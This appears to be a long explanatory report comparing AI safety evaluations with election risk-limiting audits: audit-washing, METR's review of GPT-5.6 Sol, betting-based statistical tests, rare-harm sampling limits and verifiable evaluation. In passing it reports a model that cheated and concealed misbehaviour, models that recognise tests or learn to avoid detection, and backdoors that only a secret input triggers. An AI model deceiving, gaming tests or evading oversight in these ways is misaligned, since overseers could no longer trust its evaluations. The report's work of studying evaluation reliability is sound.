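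People can also read too much into an assessment that nobody has misrepresented. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 but published a system card only for Thinking. The post argues that Pro was probably the more dangerous model and may have had no safety evaluation. Anyone who assumed the card covered both models would have been wrong, but OpenAI would be audit-washing only if it encouraged that assumption. Financial auditors have a similar problem, which Brundage and colleagues call the "expectations gap". The public tends to believe an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less.

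METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good test of the charge, because METR had limited independence and its main measurement failed. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, so it relied to some extent on OpenAI reporting those scores accurately.

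But METR discloses all this to its readers. It says that it changed none of its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The report is therefore not audit-washing, though it would be audit-washing to cite it as proof that an independent body had found the model safe.

METR's reasoning about alignment is open to more doubt. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such faults, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse ones. But catching poorly hidden faults is weak evidence that OpenAI would catch well-hidden ones. METR adds that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If so, a clean result would not be reassuring either, unless evaluators had other evidence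 that the developer's monitoring worked. METR acknowledges that getting such evidence requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide.

METR depends on developers but has still criticised them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states that the report does not adequately support this conclusion. This shows that an outside review can be more than a formality, but one published disagreement cannot show whether evaluators soften other findings to keep their access.

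Imperfect audits can also reduce harm. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are dangerous, and an audit catches half the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. Five of the 95 models that pass are dangerous, so a model that passes has about a 5% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%. That is an improvement if people treat a pass as modest evidence of safety. If they treat it as proof and use those models twice as widely, exposure to dangerous models returns to what it was without the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every audit to state its assurance level, a grade of how much the auditors checked for themselves.

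METR also defends its evaluation as a way to work out how outside testing should operate before it becomes formal. But Manheim and colleagues argue that internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that industry-led audits undermine other efforts. Their objection is strongest where a weak voluntary audit gives lawmakers an excuse not to require a better one.

### Which faults outsiders could notice

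Ordinary users would notice few of these faults. Skilled outsiders could notice more, but usually need inside information to confirm what they suspect.

| Fault | What outsiders could notice | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in the training data | Scores that fall on new questions | The training data |
| A test that measures the wrong thing | Flaws in published questions or scoring rules | Errors in private questions and answers |
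| Weak effort by testers | Users getting more out of the released model than testers did | The abilities of unreleased versions |
| Selective reporting | Anonymous variants on a public website | The discarded scores |
| Evaluation awareness | Worse behaviour in real use than in tests | Private chains of thought and the model's internal workings |
| Hidden funding | Usually nothing, until somebody speaks up | The contract |
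| Audit-washing | Claims that go beyond a published report | Claims that go beyond a confidential report |

Singh and colleagues found Meta's variants by collecting data from the Arena's website over several months, but could not see the variants' final scores. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) note in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests.

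Insiders can miss faults too. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought, so even its developer might not notice. Epoch AI had every problem and answer in FrontierMath, but it didn't warn that perhaps a third of the problems had fatal errors until about 18 months after announcing the benchmark.

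## Statistical theory: how much of the risk-limiting audit carries over to AI

Even insiders can overlook faults in an evaluation for months, so a pass would be easier to interpret if it came with a known chance of being wrong. A risk-limiting audit gives election officials such a number. Statisticians have adapted its mathematics to AI with few changes. But the audit also relies on features of elections whose equivalents are harder to find in AI, such as a fixed set of ballots and a hand count that settles who won.

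### The shared mathematics

The running score in a ballot-polling audit is an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis, in this case that the reported winner did not really win. The score starts at 1 and never falls below zero. If the hypothesis is true, the score's average value is at most 1, no matter when the auditors stop. Auditors who reject a hypothesis only when its score reaches $1/\alpha$ will reject a true one with probability at most $\alpha$, for the same reason that a gambler in a fair game seldom turns one dollar into 20.

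Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, write the score in a general form. They count a vote for the reported winner as 1, a vote for the loser as 0 and an invalid ballot as one half, so the reported winner won only if the average over all ballots is above one half. Each ballot multiplies the score by

$$1+\lambda\,(x-m)$$

where $x$ is the ballot's value, $m$ is the average value of the ballots still in the pile if the contest was a tie, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. Auditors can change the bet as they go, as long as they choose it before they see the next ballot. On the first draw $m$ is one half, so a bet of 0.4 multiplies the score by 1.2 or 0.8, as in the earlier test of a 60-40 contest.

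The formula works for any quantity with a known range. In an AI audit, $x$ could record whether a chatbot's answer was acceptable or whether a bank's software approved a loan.

The same calculation also gives a lower bound on the winner's share that rises as evidence accumulates, and the audit can stop once the bound passes one half. Auditors may keep drawing ballots after that without increasing the risk limit.

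### Auditing fairness by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, applied the method to AI and cited election audits as related work. They imagine a skeptic who bets that a system treats two groups differently, for instance, that a lender's model scores men higher than women. The skeptic starts with one dollar. Each round reveals the model's outputs for one member of each group, $y_0$ and $y_1$, and multiplies the skeptic's money by $1+\lambda(y_0-y_1)$. If the groups' average outputs are equal, the game is fair, and the skeptic has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. A learning algorithm adjusts the bet, $\lambda$, so that the money grows quickly if the averages differ. Halving the gap between the groups makes the audit roughly four times as long, just as halving the margin does in ballot polling.

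The researchers tried this on data about credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. They compared it with a conventional test repeated whenever a new batch of data arrived. The conventional test raised far too many false alarms unless it was corrected for the repetition, and the corrected version was slower than the betting test. In another trial, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the betting test detected the change while staying within its error limit.

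However, the 5% limit here applies to a different error than in an election audit. An election audit starts from the hypothesis that the reported result is wrong, so it limits the chance of accepting a wrong result. Chugg and colleagues limit the chance of flagging a fair model as unfair, because they start from the hypothesis that the model is fair. Their test will eventually catch an unfair model, but not within any guaranteed number of rounds, so a model that has set off no alarm after 1,000 rounds has not been shown to be fair.

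To protect the public as an election audit does, AI auditors must start from the hypothesis that the system is unacceptable and look for enough evidence to reject it. They must also choose a tolerance, because no sample can distinguish a system with no gap from one with a tiny gap.

### A worked example

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of last month's requests. The auditors start from the hypothesis that the rate was 1% or more, and they bet that it was really 0.2%. They draw answers from the log at random, reviewers judge each one, and the auditors update a score $T$ that starts at 1:

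$$T \leftarrow \begin{cases} T \times 0.998/0.99 & \text{if the answer is safe} \\ T \times 0.002/0.01 & \text{if it is harmful} \end{cases}$$

A safe answer raises the score by about 0.8%, and a harmful one divides it by five. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

$$0.99\times\frac{0.998}{0.99}+0.01\times 0.2 = 0.998+0.002 = 1$$

which makes it a fair game, and any higher rate makes it a losing one. Auditors who approve the claim only when the score reaches 20 will therefore approve a false claim at most 5% of the time.

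If no answer is harmful, the score reaches 20 after 373 answers. For each harmful answer, the auditors have to review about 200 more. If the true rate of harmful answers is 0.2%, they should expect to review about 620 answers.

A simpler plan would be to test a fixed number of answers and require that none be harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful answers are enough to support a claim that the harm rate is below 1%, with a 5% error limit. The betting test gives the same number if the auditors bet that the rate is zero, but a single harmful answer then multiplies the score by zero and the audit can never pass. A chatbot with a true rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the claimed limit, has about a 45% chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 299. If the auditors bet on 0.2% instead, they have to test 74 more answers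 in the best case, but they avoid failing many good systems.

A poor guess can still waste a lot of work. If the true rate is 0.5%, the company's claim is correct, but the score barely grows on average and may never reach 20. Auditors who had bet on 0.5% would have needed about 1,900 answers. Auditors can avoid most of this problem by re-estimating the rate from the answers they have already reviewed, as ALPHA does with ballots.

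### Auditors who choose what to test

Random sampling is a poor way to find a weakness that somebody already suspects. Red-teamers, who attack a model to expose its faults, follow up on whatever looks promising, and developers often test only 10 to 50 cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows what auditors can conclude from such a search.

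The auditors keep two scores. The first measures evidence against the hypothesis that the model has no failure mode, meaning that it performs well enough on every kind of input that makes up at least a certain share of its use (5% in the experiments). If this score reaches 20, the auditors have shown that the model has a failure mode. The second measures evidence against the hypothesis that their search will find a failure mode within a set number of tests. If this score reaches 20, the model has passed this particular audit. The two hypotheses contradict each other, so the auditors can test each one at the full 5% error limit.

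The paper proves that any valid method has at most a 5% chance of passing a model, even a sound one, before auditors have used the set number of tests, because the search might still turn up a flaw. It also proves that passing can establish that no failure mode exists, if auditors run enough tests and their strategy would eventually find any failure mode there was.

In one experiment, the researchers made a system worse at chemistry on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. An auditor who knew where the fault was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 questions. An automated auditor that learned from its results also did well, but auditors with fixed plans often passed the faulty system. The researchers then audited a real program that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time, above the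 83% that the audit required, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The automated auditor gradually focused on the weak categories, which average accuracy alone would have hidden.

When a system had no fault, auditors that searched more thoroughly took longer to pass it because they kept returning to its weakest areas. A quick pass can therefore indicate a weak search, though the public would probably find it more reassuring than a slow one. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming general robustness after a weak audit and repeat other researchers' concern that poor red-teaming is "security theater".

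Kaur offers a way to measure how much evidence a search provides. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Auditors trying to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts to get as much evidence. But if the attack also succeeds against 90% of safe models, its failure leaves the odds unchanged. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a report gives only the attack's success rate. Like tracking, this is hard to measure, because it requires some models already known to be safe and others known to be unsafe.

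### Many groups and limited access

A medical program may read chest X-rays well and eye scans badly. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) looks for the fastest way to detect a problem in at least one of many groups. The standard method keeps a score for each group and raises the threshold in proportion to the number of groups. With 250 groups and a 1% error limit, one group's score must reach 25,000, instead of the 100 needed for a single group.

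Multiplying the scores is much faster if most groups have a problem, but much slower if only one does, because the sound groups lower the product. Bharti and colleagues average the product with the mean of the scores, and they prove that this balanced test performs about as well as the better method in either case. In simulations with 250 groups, the product alone detected nothing in 1,000 rounds when about 1% of the groups were faulty. When 75% were faulty, the product and the balanced test both took fewer than about 50 rounds. The balanced test was also among the fastest on a real medical-image model that made biased predictions in eight of ten groups.

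Like the fairness test, these methods detect problems. Certifying that every group is sound needs no higher threshold than certifying one, because a false certificate requires a faulty group to pass its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Waudby-Smith and colleagues use this argument for elections with several winners. But each group needs its own sample, so at 373 safe answers per group, certifying 250 groups would take more than 93,000 answers. Election auditors face a related problem when many local results together decide who governs, and *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) builds its test from separate scores for each seat.

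Auditors may also have little access to the system. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) audited models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In their example, a regulator allows a gap of 5 percentage points between men and women. The auditors saw only the yes-or-no decisions, the probabilities, or the logits (the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities).

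| Data and fairness measure | True gap | Cases checked, decisions only | Cases checked, probabilities | Cases checked, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census, everyone | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult dataset, everyone | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult dataset, high earners only | 7.5 points | 2,751, mostly inconclusive | 2,757, mostly inconclusive | 2,512, mostly inconclusive |

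More access saved a lot of work in the first two cases but almost none in the third, where the gap was closer to the limit. With access to decisions alone, the audit of high earners was inconclusive in 80% of runs, although checking all 3,362 available cases gave the right answer every time. Close elections cause the same problem for risk-limiting audits.

But this method does not yet have a risk limit. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat their stopping thresholds as practical settings and claim no exact error guarantee. The audits that use probabilities or logits also measure something slightly different from the decisions that affect people, so a model could look even-handed on one of these measures but not on the other.

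### Rare harms

A 1% limit might be acceptable for rude answers but not for instructions on making a weapon. The number of tests grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the number of independent trials needed to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs at rate $r$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

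Auditors who see no failure in about 30,000 trials can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If they see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in all to reach the same conclusion. A service that met this standard could still give nearly 100,000 harmful answers in a billion requests.

AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to certify a harm rate below 1%. At lower rates, a perfect score soon becomes weak evidence. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% is 77% as likely to get a perfect score on 520 prompts as a model with half that rate. For harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a perfect score on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds that a model has the given rate rather than half of it. Nobody has measured the rates of particular weapons risks well, so Kaur does not say that any of them is this rare, but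 if one is, a larger benchmark of the same kind will not help.

Election auditors seldom need to find errors as rare as one misread ballot in 10,000, because errors at that rate almost never change who won. But a single AI answer that helps somebody make a weapon may be the outcome that matters.

The 30,000 trials also support conclusions only about the conditions the auditors sampled. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested where it seldom snows. If snow appears in 1 of every 10,000 test trips, a sample of 10,000 trips has a 37% chance of including no snow, but an owner in a snowy region drives through it almost every day. Choosing tests more carefully doesn't solve this problem in the worst case. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a harmful behaviour that only a secret input triggers, and no tester with realistic computing power can find it from the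 outside. This is a more general version of the "secret knock" in a voting machine.

Researchers have found ways to partly reduce the number of tests needed to estimate the risk of rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad answer, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, so the researchers could forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, so that an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes four steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The paper applies this method to models that produce far too much text or repeat themselves endlessly.

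Forecasting failures and breaking an event into steps both replace some of the testing with assumptions. A forecast is wrong if the pattern changes beyond the range of the tests. Breaking an event into steps works best when auditors can tell how close each answer came to failing, which is easy when the test is an answer's length but much harder when it is whether the answer gives advice on making a weapon. Both methods help auditors decide where to look, but a forecast of few failures is weaker evidence than finding few failures in a random sample of as many cases as the forecast covers.

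### Matching the parts

Each part of a risk-limiting audit has a possible counterpart in AI, but some are much better matches than others.

| Election | Closest counterpart in AI | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Reported winner | A precise claim, such as "fewer than 1% of last month's answers were harmful" | Well, if someone states the claim before the audit |
| Paper ballot | A logged answer, with a reliable verdict on whether it was right or harmful | The log exists, but often not the verdict |
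| Margin | The distance between the true rate and the limit | Well, but people have to choose the limit |
| Random sample | Random draws from the log | Well for past use, poorly for future use |
| Compliance audit | Checks that the log is complete and that the audited model is the one in use | Partly |
| Full hand count | Review of every logged answer | Only for small systems, and it cannot undo harm |

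The compliance audit carries over to AI surprisingly well. Auditors can compare the number of logged answers with billing records, much as election officials compare the number of ballots with the number of voters who signed in. In both cases, the error limit holds only if the records are good enough.

Judging the answers is a bigger problem, because people who read a chatbot's medical advice may disagree about whether it is harmful, whereas people who look at a ballot nearly always agree about which candidate the voter chose. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful answers, an audit that seems to support a harm rate below 1% really supports only a rate below 2%. If reviewers instead wrongly flag one safe answer in 200, even a perfect chatbot appears to have a harm rate of 0.5%, and at that rate the score in the worked example stops climbing.

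Companies might use another AI model instead of human reviewers to judge the answers. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that, in the worst case, no method can measure a model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right) without some correct answers to compare against. This is because a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can produce identical data until someone checks which answers are right. Auditors can still use an AI judge if humans check it on a random sample of cases. They can then estimate its error rate and allow for it, provided the human verdicts are trustworthy.

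People sometimes disagree about what auditors should measure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found it biased against Black defendants because it more often wrongly labelled them as likely to reoffend. The software's developer replied that its predictions were equally well calibrated for each group. Both sides used the same data but defined fairness differently. An election, by contrast, has a legal rule for deciding who won, and the candidates know it before anyone votes.

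AI systems and their users also keep changing after the audit. Election auditors can sample from all the ballots they care about, but a log of last month's AI use is only a guide to next month's. A new way of getting past a chatbot's safeguards can spread within hours. An average failure rate is a poor measure of the risk from attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random. A prompt that makes up one request in a million barely changes the average, yet someone who finds it can use it every time. A model may behave differently because it recognises the test, but auditors can avoid this problem by sampling its ordinary use.

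Finally, when the evidence is too weak, a risk-limiting audit goes on to a full hand count, but if an AI audit runs out of time or money, the auditors may have learned only that they can't confirm the claim. Reviewing 10 million answers at two minutes each would take more than 330,000 hours. Even a complete review would not make the model safe, and Vadlamani and colleagues note that developers often have to fix a deployed system too quickly to retrain it. Any fix changes the system, and the repaired system then needs another audit.

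An election must produce a winner, but nobody has to release an AI product, so a regulator could refuse approval until the score reaches 20. A system that breaks the limit would then win approval at most 5% of the time, with no need for a full count. But the regulator would also refuse sound systems whose auditors ran out of money before they had enough evidence.

This protection disappears if developers can keep trying. A company that submitted 20 slightly different versions of an unacceptable system, each with a 5% chance of approval, could have a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. The regulator could prevent this by starting with an error limit of 2.5% and halving it with each further attempt, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Chugg and colleagues used the same correction for one of the conventional tests in their comparison. Lowering the limit each time would also discourage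 developers from submitting systems before they were ready.

### Claims narrow enough to audit

Reported benchmark scores are the easiest AI claims to audit like an election. Suppose a company reports that experts marked 850 of its model's 1,000 answers as correct, and a customer needs a score of at least 800. For the true score to be below 800, more than 5% of the marks must be wrong in the company's favour. In that case, the chance that 59 randomly chosen marks would all be right is less than 5%, so 59 correct marks are enough to confirm that the score is at least 800. If the auditors find too many errors, they can re-mark all 1,000 answers, which is the equivalent of a full hand count.

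Such an audit confirms the score but not the quality of the test. It would have been little use for FrontierMath before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark, because auditors would have been checking answers against a faulty key. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a different kind of audit, which slightly alters a benchmark's questions to test whether it measures what it is supposed to. They found that the conclusion can result from technical details that readers never see. When they applied six checks to their own audit of two models on five benchmarks, none of the results was sound enough to count as confirmation. Their study is small, but it suggests that auditors should publish their code and settings with their conclusions.

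The logged behaviour of a deployed system is the other good candidate. A hospital whose software reads 5,000 scans a month could audit a claim about missed tumours by drawing scans at random and comparing the readings with later biopsies and follow-up visits. Some of those results would take time to arrive, and the record would still omit tumours that nobody had found. But doctors could agree in advance on what counts as a miss, and if the sample were inconclusive, they could review the whole month's scans in about 170 hours at two minutes each. Auditors could also sample the log of a chatbot with millions of users, but they could not realistically review all of it if the sample were inconclusive.

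These audits would be useful even though they only check past performance. A company that expects random checks of its log every month has a reason to keep the system working well, and customers would see a rising failure rate before it became a scandal. Chugg and colleagues' method could run continuously between monthly audits to catch sudden changes.

### Why "safe" is too broad a claim

A claim that an AI system is safe in general cannot be checked by sampling a log, because it covers uses that have not happened yet. There is also no agreed rule for what counts as a failure, and some harms are so rare that no practical number of random trials could bound their probability. Kaur concludes that for the rarest harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Srivastava suggests safeguards built into the system, monitoring after release and tools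 that examine a model's internal workings. Internal access can reduce the uncertainty, but only to the extent that the tools reliably detect the relevant behaviour.

A list of narrow claims covers only the harms that somebody thought to put on it, so auditors cannot establish the general claim by adding more of them. Zhou and colleagues prove that a strong enough auditor can in principle certify that a system has no failure mode. But their theorem assumes that the auditor's search would eventually succeed, which the audit itself cannot confirm, and in their experiments a failure mode had to affect at least 5% of inputs.

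A risk-limiting audit also rests on an assumption that no theorem can establish, which is that officials guarded the paper ballots. An unproven assumption is therefore not enough reason to reject an AI audit. But election officials can check their assumption because it concerns past events in a place they control, whereas an AI audit depends on assumptions about next year's users, whom nobody can inspect in the same way.

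A sound audit of a narrow claim can also mislead people if a company advertises it as proof of safety. Companies could help prevent this by stating the exact claim, the period it covers and the error limit wherever they announce a pass. A customer who reads "fewer than 1% of answers in May were harmful" can at least see that the claim does not cover June.

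## Transparency studies: what outsiders can check when evidence is confidential

A customer who reads that fewer than 1% of a chatbot's answers in May were harmful knows exactly what the company is claiming. The customer still can't check it, because the log of answers contains other people's conversations. The company might call itself transparent for announcing the figure at all, but the word covers three different practices:

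| What an organisation does | Election example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Announces a result | A county reports that its audit confirmed the winner | A developer publishes its model's test score |
| Describes the procedure | The county explains how it drew and read the ballots | The developer explains how it ran and marked the test |
| Releases the evidence | The county publishes its vote records, so anyone can repeat the count | The developer publishes the questions, answers and marking code, so anyone can re-mark the test |

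Outsiders can discover that a claim is false only if the evidence is released, but the public may be satisfied with less. In the survey experiments on election audits, people favoured counties that posted their results, and a summary of the procedure reassured them more than the findings did.

Even when evidence is published, outsiders can't use it to check the steps that produced it. Australia's electoral commission publishes the preferences on every Senate ballot as digital data, and several free programs let anyone redo the count. But Blom, Stark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* that scanners and software produce those data from paper ballots. Observers can watch the scanning but can't tell whether the images are accurate, and a recount of the published data would repeat any scanning error.

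A recent Australian law requires officials to compare a sample of paper ballots, at least 5,000 in a national election, with the data recorded from them. Blom and colleagues recommend that officials give observers the data for each batch before drawing the sample in public, as in a risk-limiting audit.

### Secret ballots and public proof

Publishing every ballot would be the most direct way to prove an election result to the public. The Humboldt County Election Transparency Project in California rescanned the county's ballots and published images of them for some elections. Its independent count exposed a fault that had made the official software drop 197 ballots.

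However, publishing ballots can destroy their secrecy. Bernhard and colleagues explain that voters should be unable to prove how they voted even if they want to, because otherwise someone could buy their votes or threaten them. Even without names, a ballot can be identifiable by its combination of choices. *SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, with 18 contests, which a voter could complete in more than 589,000 ways. A vote buyer could demand a vote for one candidate for governor and an odd combination of choices in the minor contests, then look for that combination among the published ballots.

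SOBA (Secrecy-preserving Observable Ballot-level Audit) avoids this by splitting up each ballot's record:

1. Officials publish a separate file for each contest. Each line contains one ballot's vote in that contest and a coded version of the ballot's identifier. Officials shuffle the lines.
2. They also publish a list of all the ballots, which gives each ballot's identifier (such as "the 275th ballot in the 39th deck") and the contests on it, but no votes.
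3. Anyone can count the contest files and see whether they produce the reported winners. Observers also check that the files and the list contain the right number of entries and that no code or identifier appears twice.
4. Officials generate a random seed in public, for instance by rolling dice, and use it to choose ballots from the list.
5. For each chosen ballot, officials fetch the paper and reveal the secret numbers that link it to its lines in the contest files. Observers check the links and compare the votes on paper with the published ones.
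6. The audit stops if there are few enough errors. Otherwise officials check more ballots, if necessary until they have counted them all by hand.

The code in the first step is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. For a ballot with identifier $b$, officials choose a long random number $u$ for each contest and publish

$$y = H(b,u)$$

where $H$ is a public function that turns its inputs into a string of fixed length. Nobody can work out $b$ from $y$ without knowing $u$. Since each contest has a different $u$, the codes for one ballot look unrelated, and a vote buyer cannot put its votes back together. Officials also cannot find a different $b$ and $u$ that give the same $y$. Without that second property, dishonest officials could wait until the dice had chosen a ballot and then link it to whichever published vote happened to match.

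Officials don't gain by losing a ballot either, because auditors treat a chosen ballot that officials cannot find as a vote for the runner-up. If a ballot has no line in a contest file, the auditors assume that the file recorded a vote for the winner. Both assumptions are the least favourable to the reported result, so Benaloh and colleagues can prove that the usual risk limit holds even if the files are faulty.

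At a 5% risk limit and a diluted margin of 5%, the settings Benaloh and colleagues suggest give a first sample of 168 ballots. The audit stops there if at most one of those ballots had an error that inflated the margin by one vote and none had an error that inflated it by two. In a county with 100,000 ballots, observers would then see fewer than 0.2% of the ballots in full, so a vote buyer would rarely see the pattern he paid for. If the reported winner actually lost, though, the audit will probably become a full hand count, which may expose every ballot to observers. Benaloh and colleagues accept this exposure as unavoidable because the public would have little reason to trust a hand count that nobody could watch.

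One person can follow enough of a SOBA audit to be convinced by it, at least within a single county. The method still needs a compliance audit and people who do the checks. Bernhard and colleagues distinguish a verifiable result from a verified one. A result is verified only if enough observers check carefully and report what they find, and the authorities act on those reports.

### What AI evaluation reports leave out

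AI evaluators seldom release enough evidence for others to repeat their tests, and their descriptions of those tests have large gaps. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. They scored each report against a checklist drawn from 25 earlier papers, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a comprehensive account.

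| Item | What a full report would explain | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | What weakens the findings | 1.30 |
| Scope | What the evaluators tested, and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| Method | How they ran the tests and interpreted the scores | 1.15 |
| Justifications | Why they chose those methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, and how to report errors | 1.10 |
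| Auditors | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | How the tests are supposed to relate to the real world | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | What the evaluators could see, and their time and budget | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who chose the evaluators and who paid them | 0.15 |

Only three reports gave details about how the evaluators were chosen, their contracts or their conflicts of interest, and those details mostly concerned people hired to take the tests for comparison with the model. None said what changes to the model would make its findings out of date. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores from 0.56 to 1.44, so the same company could disclose much more in one report than in another.

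A developer that tests its own model has no outside evaluator to describe, which might explain some of the low scores for integrity. But all seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero on that item too. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues reviewed, only eight called for reporting on integrity and only two for reporting on access.

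The scores measure how much a report explains, not how good the work was. A report could get full marks for review by saying that it had no outside review and giving a reason. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the evaluation was sound, but it does mean that readers have a better chance of judging that for themselves.

Some later reports have disclosed more. In its 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that it was under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI had the power to approve the text. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to follow a standard structure and state the conditions under which its findings hold. The findings would lapse automatically when those conditions changed. This would fill the gap that Staufer and colleagues found in all 20 reports.

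### Why developers cannot publish everything

A developer that published its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, would give away its main product. Even the model's answers to a test could help a rival train an imitation. Logs of ordinary use contain personal information, and the full results of a weapons test might show readers which prompts get past the model's safeguards. Publishing test questions also makes them unreliable for testing later models. But secrecy can let errors persist, as when FrontierMath's faulty answers went uncorrected for about 18 months.

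Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust in the most advanced AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. They propose that auditors see the confidential material, give their full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publish a summary or a redacted version.

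The public version of a report on a biological weapons test can still give the number of questions, who wrote them, whether the model's safeguards were switched off, how long the testers had, and the score with its margin of error, without printing any of the questions. It can also disclose who paid for the test and which risks nobody tested. Staufer and colleagues note that redaction is a simple and well-established way to protect the rest. Confidentiality is a weak justification for the omissions they found most often, since disclosing who paid an evaluator, for example, would not help anyone build a weapon.

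Even with a fuller report, readers have to take the evaluator's word for the score. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have been working on ways to let outsiders check a score while the model and the questions stay secret.

### Checking a score without seeing the test

The easiest method uses the same kind of commitment as SOBA. Before testing starts, the developer publishes a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator publishes a hash of the questions, the answer key and the marking code. An auditor with access to the files can later confirm that they match the hashes, so neither party can secretly replace them after seeing the results.

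However, hashes don't show that anyone ran the test. A developer could also commit to 27 versions of a model and reveal only the one that did best, unless the rules required the developer to account for every commitment.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the test took place. It is a piece of data that lets anyone check that a statement is true without seeing the secrets behind it. For example, it could prove that the model with a certain hash answered 85% of the questions correctly. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) tried this on several small models in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Their language model had only 250,000 weights, and each proof took about 46 minutes. Because each proof covered one token (a word or part of a word), a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would have taken about 32 days on one machine.

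Two years later, proofs were practical for much larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) used one graphics processor (GPU) to prove 4,096 tokens of text from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds. The proof cost about 6 cents and took between 41 and 50 times as long as running the model. That would be too expensive for every customer's conversation but affordable for an occasional test. If each question and answer came to 4,096 tokens, proving a 1,000-question test would cost about $64 and take about 26 hours.

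About 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights, so Sable suits models that are already public. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which hides the weights. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time, and by default each proof covers only the next token. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to read the prompt.

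Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas companies normally run models with rounded decimals, which can give slightly different results on different equipment. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A proven score therefore belongs to a slightly different model from the one customers use, unless they get the whole-number version too.

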